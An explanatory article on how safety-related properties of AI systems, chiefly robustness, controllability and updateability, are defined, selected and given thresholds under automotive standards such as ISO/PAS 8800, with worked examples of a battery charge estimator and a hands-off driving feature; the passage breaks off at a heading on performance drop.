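# Safety-related properties of AI systems: how robustness, controllability and updateability are defined, scoped and given thresholds

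## What counts as a safety-related property of an AI system?

A safety-related property of an AI system is a characteristic whose absence or weakness can contribute to harm, and which engineers therefore use when they argue that a product is safe. One example is robustness, the ability of a system to maintain its performance when conditions change. Nobody can check a large trained neural network rule by rule, as they could an ordinary program, so makers of cars, machines and medical devices argue instead that the network has certain properties to a sufficient degree. The specification that covers these properties most directly is *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), from the International Organization for Standardization.

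### Faults and functional insufficiencies

Suppose a car has a camera and a neural network that detects road signs. The car approaches a stop sign half covered in snow, with the sun low behind it. The network does not detect the sign, so the car does not brake.

Functional safety is the discipline that deals with faults such as a failed memory cell in the processor or a wrong label that a programmer has attached to one of the network's outputs. Its general standard is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508, and its standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262. Engineers in this field first focused on random hardware failures. When software took over safety functions, they turned to systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design or development and which only a change to the design or the process can remove. This history appears in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report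 on AI in safety functions, whose text is identical to that of the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

Alternatively, the camera, processor and code may all have worked as built, and the network may have missed the sign because few of its training images showed signs in that state. Another road-vehicle standard, ISO 21448, addresses this case under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that the standard's central term, functional insufficiency, covers both performance insufficiencies and insufficiencies of specification. The car has a performance insufficiency if the designers asked for a detector that copes with snow and the network cannot do it, and an insufficiency of specification if nobody thought of snow.

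An insufficiency can go unnoticed for years until the right circumstances arise. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a triggering condition, which is a combination of circumstances on the road, activates the insufficiency in one element of the vehicle. That element then produces an erroneous output, which contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. For the stop sign, the triggering condition is snow together with low sun, the insufficiency is a poor detection rate for partly hidden signs, the output error is a missed sign, and the hazardous behaviour is a failure to brake. ISO 21448 calls the erroneous output an "output insufficiency". *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) applies the term to both missed objects and ghost objects, which the detector reports although nothing is there.

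The line between fault and insufficiency is harder to draw for AI than the two standards suggest. ISO 26262 deals with hazards that arise when a system deviates from its specified behaviour, but a trained network often has no complete written specification. TR 5469 describes the choice of training data as a replacement for the formal specification. An engineer looking at the missed stop sign may therefore be unable to tell whether thin training data was a design mistake or a limit of the technology. *STEAM & MoSAFE* places the functional insufficiencies of components under both standards, but finds that ISO 26262 does not adequately cover those of AI components.

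ISO's PAS 8800 adapts clauses of ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of an AI system and extends the concepts of ISO 21448 to cover functional insufficiencies. It also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its own performance, because ISO 21448 applies only where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings through sensors. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) examines a similar case, an AI function that estimates a car battery's charge, and finds ISO 26262 and PAS 8800 sufficient because the function needs no complex sensors.

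### Models, systems and measurements

The claim that a sign detector is robust is incomplete unless it specifies what the detector includes. The AI model is the trained function alone, here the network that turns pixels into a list of signs with confidence scores. An AI component is a part that contains or supports a model, such as the network together with the software library that runs it. The AI system is the complete function, including the pre-processing that crops and brightens each image and the post-processing that drops doubtful detections and tracks signs between frames. The encompassing system is the larger product that uses the output, in this case the vehicle with its map, planner and brakes. A model can miss a sign in one frame without the AI system missing it, because the tracking software can pick it up from another frame a fraction of a second later. PAS 8800 applies to the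 AI system and its models, and ISO leaves hazard analysis to the engineers responsible for the vehicle.

Two further terms describe the conditions under which a claim holds. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which an automated system is designed to operate. The input space is the set of inputs that an AI system has to handle, and engineers describe it both in real-world terms (types of sign, distances, amount of snow) and by data format (resolution, brightness range, frame rate). The distinction affects how engineers diagnose the missed stop sign. If the ODD excludes snow, the question is why the car was driving itself in snow. If the ODD includes snow but the input space omits snow-covered signs, the engineers made their mistake when they translated the ODD into the input space.

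A metric is a defined measurement, such as the share of signs that the detector misses. A key performance indicator (KPI) is a metric that a team has chosen to track a goal, and a threshold is the value that the KPI must reach or must not exceed. Suppose engineers show the detector 10,000 images that each contain one sign, and it misses 120. The miss rate is 1.2%, which is within a threshold of 2%. But if 200 of the images show signs partly covered by snow, and 60 of the misses are among them, the miss rate for those signs is 30%. TR 5469 warns that a metric reduces information, which can obscure safety issues. A team that knew about the snow would track the miss rate on partly covered signs as a separate KPI with its own threshold.

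These numbers are useful for safety when they support a claim. An assurance argument, or safety case, is a structured set of claims, reasons and evidence that a system is acceptably safe. For example, a claim near the top might be "the vehicle stops at stop signs throughout its ODD". A claim further down might be "the detector is robust to partial covering", with the measured miss rate as evidence.

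### From generic property to safety-related property

Most lists of AI system characteristics serve purposes other than safety. A property is safety-related if one can trace a path from a weakness in it to harm, which in functional safety means injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. TR 5469 takes this definition of harm from IEC 61508, along with a definition of safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable.

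How a property affects safety depends on how the system is used. Explainability, the capacity of a system to give people an understandable account of what influenced its result, can matter for reasons of courtesy or law, but it can also affect safety. In an example from the same technical report, a lack of explanation could lead to a crash. A self-driving car slows down on black ice, and the driver, who has not noticed the ice and does not understand why the car is going slowly, takes over the controls. Energy consumption is usually an environmental or commercial concern, but it becomes safety-related if the processor overheats and slows down, so that the detector reports the sign too late for the car to brake. For this reason, TR 5469 leaves the selection of safety-related properties to each application, and this selection has its own methods.

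ISO also relied on properties because it judged that AI applications vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for it to write detailed requirements that would reduce residual risk (the risk left after all protective measures) to an acceptable level. PAS 8800 therefore concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument for each project, and ISO says its properties "can be used to construct a convincing safety assurance claim". Engineers also use the properties earlier in development. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), engineers who follow PAS 8800 derive the requirements for an AI system partly from its safety properties. They combine these properties with functional requirements, safety requirements that the vehicle's engineers have allocated to the AI system, the definition of the input space,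 safety analyses, and insufficiencies found in operation.

*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) points out that PAS 8800 assumes the system-level safety analysis and requirements are already finished. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that this assumption fails for level 3 automation, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions and a human must take over on request. It argues that existing standards do not show how to derive error rates for the AI components from an acceptable risk for the vehicle. If this is right, a team can follow PAS 8800 and identify the right properties, but still be unable to justify how much of each it needs.

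The introduction to PAS 8800 describes the properties as a subset of the generic AI properties in ISO/IEC 22989, the AI vocabulary standard (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*, 2022). ISO takes its AI definitions from that vocabulary unless they conflict with a safety definition, which then prevails. Controllability is an obvious candidate for such a conflict, since ISO 26262 already uses the word for something else.

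### Two lists compared

Published documents share a vocabulary but list different properties. Clause 8 of TR 5469 covers "properties and related risk factors", and its headings mix the two. Transparency, for example, is a property of the system, whereas the complexity of the environment is external to it. The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), an annex published by the European Defence Agency, has more than forty entries in five groups. Each entry has a definition and a line for metrics.

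| Subject | TR 5469, clause 8 | TAID Working Group | Metric in the TAID annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | No heading | Entry under systems and software engineering | Measure delays, errors and deviations; introduce errors; simulate attacks |
| Resistance to adversarial inputs | Own heading | Part of the entry on reliability | One of five cases to evaluate |
| Human control | "Level of automation and control" | Controllability under systems and software engineering; autonomy under safety | Reference to two other ISO/IEC documents; none for autonomy |
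| Transparency and explainability | One joint heading | Separate entries, with another for interpretability | Scoring factors and suggested methods |
| Change in the environment | Own heading, with data drift and concept drift | No entry for drift; generalisation comes nearest | Performance on different data sets |
| Hardware | Random hardware failures | Capacity of the hardware to run the AI | None |
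| Maturity of the technology | Own heading | No entry | – |
| Updateability | No heading | No entry; maintainability comes nearest | Maintainability index |

The defence annex has an odd group of properties headed "Safety Properties". It contains self-protection of the AI against tampering and misuse, autonomy, levels of autonomy for weapons, certification, and sovereignty (the control that states keep over the technology). None of the five has a metric. Robustness and controllability are in another group, among general software properties. The "Safety Properties" group alone is nearly useless for a safety argument about a car.

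Even where the annex has an entry under "metrics", the content varies. For availability it is a formula, the mean time to failure divided by the sum of the mean time to failure and the mean time to recovery. For robustness it is a list of things to try, without a unit or a scale. The working group also took several definitions from outside ISO/IEC 22989, whose general vocabulary evidently does not cover everything that engineers want to measure. The definitions of generalisation and stability come from the European aviation safety agency, EASA. The definition of specifiability, the extent to which a list of requirements can describe an AI component completely, comes from a white paper on certification.

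TR 5469 is more concrete in its worked examples than in clause 8. For a camera-based driving function, Annex B lists seven properties, each paired with a question. They include generalisation (can the network interpolate across its inputs?), domain shift (is it working on the kind of data it learned from?) and "robustness-safeness" (can a small disturbance change the output?). The set for a warehouse robot that must stop before it hits someone adds verifiability and transparency and drops generalisation, diversity and confidence. The names vary even within the robot example, where the text lists transparency but the table that follows lists explainability instead.

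The same annex shows how a property can be made measurable. For the driving function, it divides specifiability at the training stage into the data set specification and the labelling policy. The indicators for the data set are its coverage and distribution. In the labelling example, two people mark every image independently and a third checks a random 10%. The annex sets no thresholds, so it doesn't define how much coverage is enough.

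### Robustness, controllability and updateability

The TAID Working Group attributes its definitions of robustness and controllability to ISO/IEC 22989. Robustness is a system's ability to maintain the level of performance its developers intended under any circumstances. No real detector meets that standard if "any" is taken literally, so a usable claim has to name the circumstances. Controllability means that a human or another external agent can intervene in the system's functioning. The working group adds a second sentence about a tester's ability to manipulate inputs and parameters. This is a separate idea that comes from software testing, and a system could make such manipulation easy for a tester while giving a driver no way to intervene.

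Updateability has no settled standard definition, but a workable one is the ability to change a deployed AI system in a planned way while keeping its safety justified. Neither list has an entry for it, although TR 5469 treats updates as a remedy for drift, the gradual departure of real conditions from those in the training data. It warns that someone must know when an update is safe and must be able to detect a failed one. Maintainability, the nearest entry in the defence annex, concerns how easily developers can keep software running and adapt it. For AI, keeping safety justified is harder than making the change. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) points out that fine-tuning a model changes its weights and so makes earlier validation obsolete. A car whose network engineers can easily replace is highly maintainable, but each replacement may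 leave its safety case out of date.

### The standing of the documents

None of these lists is mandatory. PAS 8800, first published in December 2024, is a publicly available specification, which needs less consensus than a full International Standard. It covers the subject in Annex D, "Detailed considerations on safety-related properties of AI systems", which takes up about two of its 172 pages. The annex is informative, which means that it offers guidance and sets no requirements. TR 5469, published in January 2024, is a technical report and is informative throughout.

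Both are due to be replaced. ISO marked PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026. The committee abandoned its first proposals, which were for a two-part specification of the same rank, and ISO closed the one for Part 2 on 16 March. On 7 October 2026 ISO registered two projects for International Standards, which rank higher. They are *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. Part 1 is meant to set the vocabulary for the whole series, so it is the natural place for agreed definitions of the properties. The wording of the scope has already changed from "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" in PAS 8800 to just "AI errors" in the new series. The new term will need a definition broad enough to cover both the snow-covered sign and the failed memory cell.

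The planned successor to TR 5469 is a three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* entered the work programme in May 2024. The comment period on a committee draft of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. TR 5469 describes properties and risk factors, while Part 1 will set requirements for them, according to the scope in *Artificial intelligence*, published by the German standards body DIN.

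The committee's working group on AI safety has also begun to address the shortage of metrics for road vehicles. On 2 June 2026 it started two more projects, which the German body lists as *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

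## How does a safety analysis choose which properties matter?

In a safety analysis, engineers choose properties by working backwards from harm. They start with a hazard of the whole vehicle, ask which outputs of the AI system could cause it and what could cause those outputs, and select a property if it would limit one of those causes. The vehicle's engineers do the first part of this work. The AI team receives the result as a safety requirement and has to turn it into something it can build and test.

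### From a hazard to a refined requirement

A pedestrian detector for an automated car, which Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, uses as his example, can illustrate the whole sequence:

1. The hazard is that the car hits a pedestrian because it did not brake.
2. The vehicle's engineers allocate a requirement to the AI system. It must detect each pedestrian within a critical range in any sequence of N images, often enough and accurately enough to avoid a collision. They set N, the range and the rates for the particular car.
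3. The AI team lists the output errors that would violate the requirement, such as a missed pedestrian, a wrong position or a wrong class.
4. For each error, the team looks for causes. The network may miss a pedestrian because a little sensor noise changes its output, or because its training images included few people in wheelchairs.
5. The team selects a property that limits each cause. Robustness limits the effect of noise, and generalisation (good performance on examples outside the training data) limits the effect of the missing wheelchairs.
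6. The team writes a refined requirement. For robustness, it could be that the miss rate rises by no more than one percentage point when noise and lighting vary within stated limits.

Steps four and five are close together in practice, because engineers often name an insufficiency after the property that is missing. Burton's own analysis does this, as four of its entries show:

| Output error | Insufficiency | Cause | Measure during design | Measure during operation |
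|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Lack of robustness | Sensitivity to minor changes in the input | Training on deliberately altered images | Robustness certificates |
| Missed pedestrian | Lack of generalisation | Incomplete specification | Balanced training set | Comparison with sensor data |
| Wrong class | Unreliable confidence values | Uncalibrated scores | Rescaling of the scores | None |
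| False detection | Lack of generalisation | Shift in the data | None | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |

The third entry concerns calibration, which means that a confidence score matches the actual chance of being right. About 80% of the objects that a calibrated detector reports with a score of 0.8 are really there.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide built around a stop-sign detector, restates PAS 8800's rule that each refined requirement in the sixth step must trace to one of two origins. The first is an assumption, a critical scenario or a safety requirement allocated to the AI system. The second is a possible root cause of a functional insufficiency or triggering condition, or a factor that influences it, and the requirement must then also address that cause or factor. The team must justify that each requirement is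 reasonable, and must report to the vehicle's engineers if the AI system fails a requirement or meets it in only part of the input space.

Under this rule, a team cannot require a network to be explainable just because explainability appears on a list. It would need to show, for instance, that engineers cannot find a certain kind of labelling error without explanations of the network's output. But the rule only excludes requirements that have no reason behind them. It does not reveal requirements that are missing because nobody thought of a cause, so whether the set is complete depends on the causal analysis.

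### The cause-and-effect model

ISO/PAS 8800 includes a causal model for deriving safety requirements and risk-reduction measures. The model extends the causal chain in ISO 21448 back to the root causes of each insufficiency. UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an example. The specification of the training data omits a kind of animal, so the data set contains no pictures of it. When the animal appears on the road, the AI model fails to detect it or misclassifies it, and the car may hit it.

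The example shows why the choice of property depends on the root cause. Here the cause is a gap in the training set, so the relevant property is the coverage of the data. A team that knew only that the detector sometimes missed animals might instead decide to improve robustness, and test the detector on noisy and blurred pictures. The detector could pass all of these tests and still miss the animal, because the test set would have the same gap as the training set.

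Burton urged in his paper that PAS 8800 refer to a causal model. He based his own model on an older one from dependability engineering, in which a fault leads to an error and an error leads to a failure. In his version, an error of the AI model becomes a failure of the AI system only if the post-processing does not compensate for it. Engineers can therefore interrupt the chain by removing causes during design or by stopping errors from spreading during operation.

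This choice affects how much of each property the model needs. If post-processing reliably removes isolated false detections, the team can tune the network to miss fewer pedestrians, even if it raises more false alarms. If nothing downstream can recover a missed pedestrian, the network's design and training alone must prevent misses.

### What failure mode analysis and STPA contribute

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts of a system. Engineers list how each part can fail, the effects and causes of each failure, and the controls that would detect it. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) describes how they also score the likelihood of occurrence and of detection from 1 to 10, and use a combined risk number to decide what to fix first. Burton's table is a variant of this method. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a broader version for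 AI that covers data, tools and organisations as well as models, and links each failure mode to an observable signal. Its failure modes include miscalibration, changes in the data and unclear escalation paths among staff.

FMEA helps identify many properties because many of a model's failure modes are the absence of a property, but it tends to examine one part and one failure at a time. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts with the losses that engineers want to prevent. They draw the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback, then look for unsafe commands and the scenarios that could lead to them. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), the method assumes that interactions between components can cause accidents even when no component has failed. A command,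 or "control action", can be unsafe in four ways: the controller does not give it, gives it when it causes a hazard, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too briefly.

When a car must alert its driver to resume control, its perception network may correctly recognise the end of the ODD and the alert may work as specified, but the driver may need two seconds more than the designers assumed. An FMEA of the network would not reveal this problem. *UniSTPA* (2025) applies STPA to driving systems that use learned models all the way from sensors to driving decisions, and traces late takeover prompts to ODD monitoring, communication delays, decision thresholds and human-machine interaction. Addressing these causes requires properties such as timeliness and controllability, which have little to do with the network's accuracy.

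STPA is also difficult to apply to AI. Its steps fit engineered components well, but a trained network does not divide neatly into components. *RL-STPA* (2026) argues that engineers must reinterpret the steps for learned control policies. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) extends the method to the development process and to the detailed functions of the learned part. This version identified hazards that ordinary STPA missed, but it was more complex and took more time.

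*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA and FMEA on conventional software. Participants who used STPA were on average 12% more effective than those who used FMEA, but needed 22 minutes more. The result supports using STPA where interactions matter, but it cannot show which method is better at finding the insufficiencies of a neural network. Teams can use both methods on the same system. PAS 8800 includes an STPA example in an annex.

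### A battery estimator

In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, a team at RISE Research Institutes of Sweden analysed a neural network that estimates a battery's state of charge, the percentage of its capacity that remains. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and, in extreme cases, go into thermal runaway. The most severe hazard is the battery releasing gas into the passenger compartment, so the team paid particular attention to underestimates.

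The estimator acts as a sensor, so the team took its possible output errors from the sensor failure modes in ISO 26262. A sensor's signal can be out of range, offset from the true value, stuck at a plausible value, or oscillating. A simple monitor without AI uses voltage and temperature to block the network's output before thermal runaway. The team assigned each safety measure in the standard to either the monitor or the network. Three concerns remained for the network: detecting stuck and oscillating signals during operation, detecting stuck and offset signals with test patterns, and handling out-of-range inputs. Because the function is learned, the team also required the training data to represent real use and remain valid over time.

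The experiment addressed the second of the three concerns. The team took an existing network that makes each estimate from 300 time steps of voltage, current and temperature. Each input value is a 64-bit number, and the team forced one bit at a time to 0 or 1 for a whole discharge cycle. They tested bits 3 to 64 of all three inputs, a total of 372 faults, and compared the resulting estimates with those from clean data.

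Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. The size of the disturbance was a poor predictor of its effect. When the team forced bits to 0, the temperature data changed the most, but these changes affected the estimates the least.

The effect also depended on the charge level. Forcing bit 11 of the voltage to 1 had a large effect only below about 44% charge. The network's inputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the scaled voltage falls below 0.5 as the battery empties. Computers store numbers above 0.5 in this range with bit 11 already set to 1, so the fault changes nothing. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the bit is 0, and forcing it to 1 multiplies the value by four, so 0.4 becomes 1.6. A range check would catch an input of 1.6. But forcing one of the first few bits to 0 makes the input almost zero, which is within the range, so catching that fault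 takes a plausibility check, such as a comparison with the other sensors.

The team found a weakness but did not show whether the network is robust enough. They set no limit for an acceptable error, and they measured how far the estimates moved from the network's estimates on clean inputs, not from the real charge. The data covered only discharging, although overcharging is the danger. The team considers the results relevant to charging too, since an estimate that is too low at the end of a discharge could carry over into the next charge. They left evaluating the monitor for later work.

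### A hands-off driving feature

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, a paper by Qualcomm engineers, analyses a feature that steers the car while the driver has their hands off the wheel but remains responsible. An AI perception module decides whether the car is inside the feature's operational design domain (ODD), which here means on a motorway. The hazard arises when the car is on a similar road near a motorway and the module wrongly classifies it as being on the motorway. The feature then offers to take over the steering, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

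The engineers rated this hazard under two standards. ISO 26262 uses severity, exposure (how often the situation occurs) and controllability, which in that standard means how easily the people involved can avoid the harm. They chose S2 (severe injuries, with survival probable), E2 (low probability) and C2 (normally controllable). This combination falls below ASIL A, the lowest automotive safety integrity level, so ISO 26262 required no special safety measures. One class higher on any scale would have produced ASIL A. ISO 21448 required an assessment of the residual risk because neither severity nor controllability was zero. If the engineers had stopped after the first rating, they might never have selected any properties for the module.

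For the sake of the example, the engineers assumed that the residual risk was too high. They started from a baseline requirement that the car use diverse sensing to make sure it is inside the ODD, and derived nine refined requirements, most of which appear here in shortened form:

| Origin | Refined requirement |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Accuracy falls by less than 1% with GPS errors of ±5 m, camera noise, and light to moderate rain or fog |
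| Reliability | At least 99% of classifications are correct, with no more than one false classification in ten hours |
| Bias and fairness | Accuracy differs by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, and between dry and wet roads |
| Safety analysis | The module computes a confidence score at least five times a second; below 0.80, the system requests a safe state within 100 ms |
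| Functional insufficiencies | The module checks its sensors every 10 minutes, and the car slows to 10 km/h if the position drifts by more than 3 m in 30 seconds |
| Measures on and off the vehicle | The module combines GPS, camera and radar at least ten times a second, and updates its map every 24 hours |

This is a proof of concept. The engineers injected no faults and tested no module, so the numbers are examples of how a requirement could be written, not test results.

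Some of the numbers also do not fit together. At five classifications a second, the module makes 180,000 in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong, but the same requirement allows only one error in that time. The two limits are compatible only if they apply to different things, such as single readings and whole incidents. The robustness requirement covers GPS errors of up to 5 m, and the sensor check reacts to errors above 10 m, so neither covers a steady error of 7 m, which could be enough to put the car on the wrong one of two parallel roads.

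### Why the two analyses selected different properties

Both teams selected robustness, but they need to test for different disturbances. The battery system has to tolerate corrupted numbers from three sensors, while the driving feature has to tolerate poor GPS reception, camera noise and bad weather.

The Qualcomm engineers' fairness requirement, which concerns types of road rather than groups of people, has no counterpart in the battery study, because a battery estimator doesn't need information about whether the car is in a town or in the country. The estimator must work across temperatures, battery ages and discharge rates, so the RISE team emphasised representative training data. Their experiment used a network for a single temperature, 25 °C, so it did not test performance across temperatures.

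The importance of response time differs just as much. A car that has left its ODD at motorway speed travels about three metres in 100 ms, so a late alert can contribute directly to a crash. A battery's charge changes over minutes and hours, so a 100 ms delay in estimating it makes little difference. It is also essential that the driver can take back control from the driving feature, whereas nobody in the car can take over estimating the charge.

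Which properties matter depends on the system's design as well as its function. The battery's monitor can prevent thermal runaway using simple measurements, so safety depends less on the network. Without the monitor, the RISE team would need far stronger evidence that the network is robust, even though its task would be the same. The driving module has no equally simple substitute, so the engineers combined several sensors and relied on the module's own confidence.

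### The checklist objection

The two teams also chose their properties differently. The RISE team identified robustness by starting from failure modes. The Qualcomm engineers applied robustness, reliability and fairness in their second step, before the safety analysis, and gave no reason for choosing these three. Their list omits calibration, although the request for a safe state depends on the confidence score, so a module that is confident but wrong would keep the feature running on the wrong road.

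Critics of property lists can point to cases like this. A team that starts from a list may measure each item and conclude that the product is safe, without asking what else could go wrong. The list may also be out of date. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines large language models in vehicles and finds that the solutions in PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 do not fully cover them. PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, which is whether a system acts in line with human values.

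Even a complete list of properties is not enough, because separate measurements can hide a dangerous combination. Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss 10 of 200 frames, which meets a 5% limit. The first detector's misses are scattered, and the tracking software fills the gaps. The second misses ten frames in a row, so at ten frames a second and 72 km/h, the car travels 20 metres without detecting the pedestrian.

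Defenders of properties reply that nobody should treat them as proof of safety. They are intermediate claims in an assurance argument, which is how ISO presents them. Burton expresses the step from properties to safety as a formula, which in simplified form is:

(E₁ ≥ VT₁ and E₂ ≥ VT₂ and … and Eₙ ≥ VTₙ) ⇒ind 1 − λ ≥ AC

Each E is the measured value of a property and each VT is its target. λ is the failure rate of the AI system, and AC is the lowest acceptable probability that the system meets the requirement. The label "ind" marks the arrow as inductive, which means the measurements make the conclusion more credible but do not guarantee it. Burton calls this step a "leap of faith" and wants engineers to make it as small as possible. They have to argue that each property is correlated with dangerous failures and that their method measures it accurately.

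This is a good answer to the objection that properties are meant to entail safety, and it gives reviewers something to challenge. In Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases, engineers add "side claims" that justify each step of the reasoning and "defeaters", or reasons a step might fail. The run of ten missed frames would be a defeater for the claim that a 5% miss rate is sufficient. The team would then have to add a limit on consecutive misses.

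The reply is weaker on completeness, since a defeater helps only if somebody thinks of it. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) points out that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to break down a claim so that the argument covers every relevant safety concern. The paper proposes a template based on phases of development and six kinds of cause, including people, machines and the environment. This should reduce oversights, but a team can still fill in the template mechanically, as it can any other list.

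The evidence for the inductive step is also thin. Burton observed that machine learning research mostly optimises individual properties, without making clear whether this would ever produce acceptable safety. In the driving feature, a module that only just meets the reliability requirement makes one false classification in ten hours, or one in 1,000 km at 100 km/h. The engineers' example of a risk target is no more than one undesired event in a million kilometres, so the module needs an additional argument that at most one false classification in a thousand leads to an undesired event. That fraction depends on how often a similar road runs beside a motorway and how quickly drivers notice the mistake, and none of the three properties measures either of these. The engineers propose to estimate the risk in validation tests and tighten the requirements if it is too high, for example by raising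 the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. This would help only if the module's confidence drops when it is wrong.

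## What does robustness mean, and how is it measured?

The Qualcomm engineers' robustness requirement limited how much a module's accuracy may fall in poor conditions. The RISE team instead corrupted a network's inputs and measured how much its estimates changed. A network can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to measure the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, the technical report *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 1*, surveys the methods (ISO, 2021). Part 2, an International Standard, covers mathematical proof (ISO, 2023). Part 3, on statistical methods, has the most detailed rules on thresholds, but these may change because it is still a draft, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (ISO, 2025). ISO prepared the draft for comment in December 2025, closed voting on 28 April 2026, and still lists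 it as under development.

### What a robustness claim has to specify

ISO's phrase "under any circumstances" also appears in Part 1, with a note that the circumstances can include hardware failure. Narrowing the phrase a little does not make it testable. For example, ISO describes a goal that a network be robust to inputs dissimilar to its training data. The same network could completely meet or fail this goal, depending on which inputs the tester picks. ISO's improved version adds that the inputs come from the same domain and that the tester uses listed metrics, but it still doesn't specify how dissimilar an input may be.

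ISO's draft of Part 3 goes further. A team must document the intended domain and the atypical conditions it will test, and also the expected response if the test method needs one. For the stop-sign detector, a team could write:

- Domain: stop signs 10 to 60 metres away, in daylight, at least 20 pixels wide in the image.
- Perturbation (the change to the input): snow that covers up to 30% of the sign's face.
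- Expected response: the detector still reports a stop sign.

A sign 12 pixels wide is outside this domain, so missing it would not count against the detector. Part 2 similarly describes the domain of a face detector as faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, typically with more than 70% of the face visible.

The draft distinguishes in-domain robustness, which covers rare or difficult conditions inside the intended domain, from out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness, which covers conditions outside it. Its example is a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Background speech, a poor microphone and English loanwords test in-domain robustness, while Austrian German tests OOD robustness. A change in the proportions of familiar inputs also counts as OOD. If the developers assumed equal numbers of men and women, but 80% of the actual speakers are men, overall performance can change even though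 each type of voice was expected.

For a car, the boundary depends on how the team defined the domain. If the domain includes snow, missing a snowy sign counts towards failing a requirement. If it excludes snow, engineers can use the miss only to learn what to expect when the car encounters snow anyway. The draft blurs this boundary by describing robustness to distribution shift (data that differ statistically from the training data) in its clause on in-domain robustness, even though it defines differently distributed data as OOD.

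A system can also be robust even if its network is not. If the car detects unfamiliar conditions and hands control to the driver, the draft allows the team to test how well the car detects those conditions instead of how well the network performs in them.

### Stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability

The expected response can take several forms. One is stability, which the draft defines as the output not changing under a specified perturbation. Stability suits classifiers, such as one that reports whether a stop sign is present.

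Sensitivity is how much a model's output or confidence changes when its input changes. This measure suits networks that estimate a quantity. For example, rain may shift the estimated distance to a pedestrian by 0.3 m, which is acceptable if the limit is 0.5 m. The RISE team analysed sensitivity in its bit-fault experiment but set no limit on acceptable change.

Relevance concerns which parts of the input influence the output. In Part 2, ISO gives the example of checking whether a network identifies a vehicle from pixels on a specific part, such as the wheels. Two networks can rely on quite different pixels and both be acceptable, so ISO suggests settling disagreements between experts by a procedure such as a vote. In its draft of Part 3, ISO warns that the analysis is valid for only one input at a time and that generalising from it amplifies the bias of whoever interpreted the results.

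Reachability applies when a network controls something step by step. For an aircraft that follows a network's advice on avoiding collisions, it concerns whether any sequence of advice and movement ends in a collision. The draft recommends statistical tests of reachability only where the network has a small output space, because a sample of sequences can miss one that ends in failure.

None of these is the same as robustness. Part 1 notes that a system can be robust or stable without being both. For example, a detector that never reports any sign is perfectly stable but not robust.

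### Local robustness as a formula

Most research on robustness uses a precise version of stability. For a classifier f, an input x and a distance ε (epsilon), f is locally robust at x if:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for the distance between two images. Researchers often define it as the largest change in any single pixel value. With ε = 2/255, each pixel may independently become up to two levels lighter or darker on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

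The formula compares the network's output with its own earlier output, so a network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign still satisfies the formula if it makes the same mistake for every x′. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained image classifiers, therefore requires f(x′) to equal the correct label, so that a "robustly wrong" network does not count as robust.

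The region around x can also have other shapes. In Part 2's example, it contains every image made by rotating a picture of a car by up to 5 degrees, and the system must still classify each one as a car. Either way, the result holds only for that picture, not for others in the test set. A global property would cover every valid input. ISO considers this practical where each input has a meaning, as in a collision-avoidance network whose inputs describe the state of the aircraft. Specifying which grids of pixels are valid pictures of a road is much harder.

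Nobody can test every small change to even one image. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 values. If each value can take five levels, there are about 10^8,589 images within ε = 2/255 of the original. Engineers therefore have to sample these images, search them for a failure, or prove a property that holds for all of them.

### Performance drop

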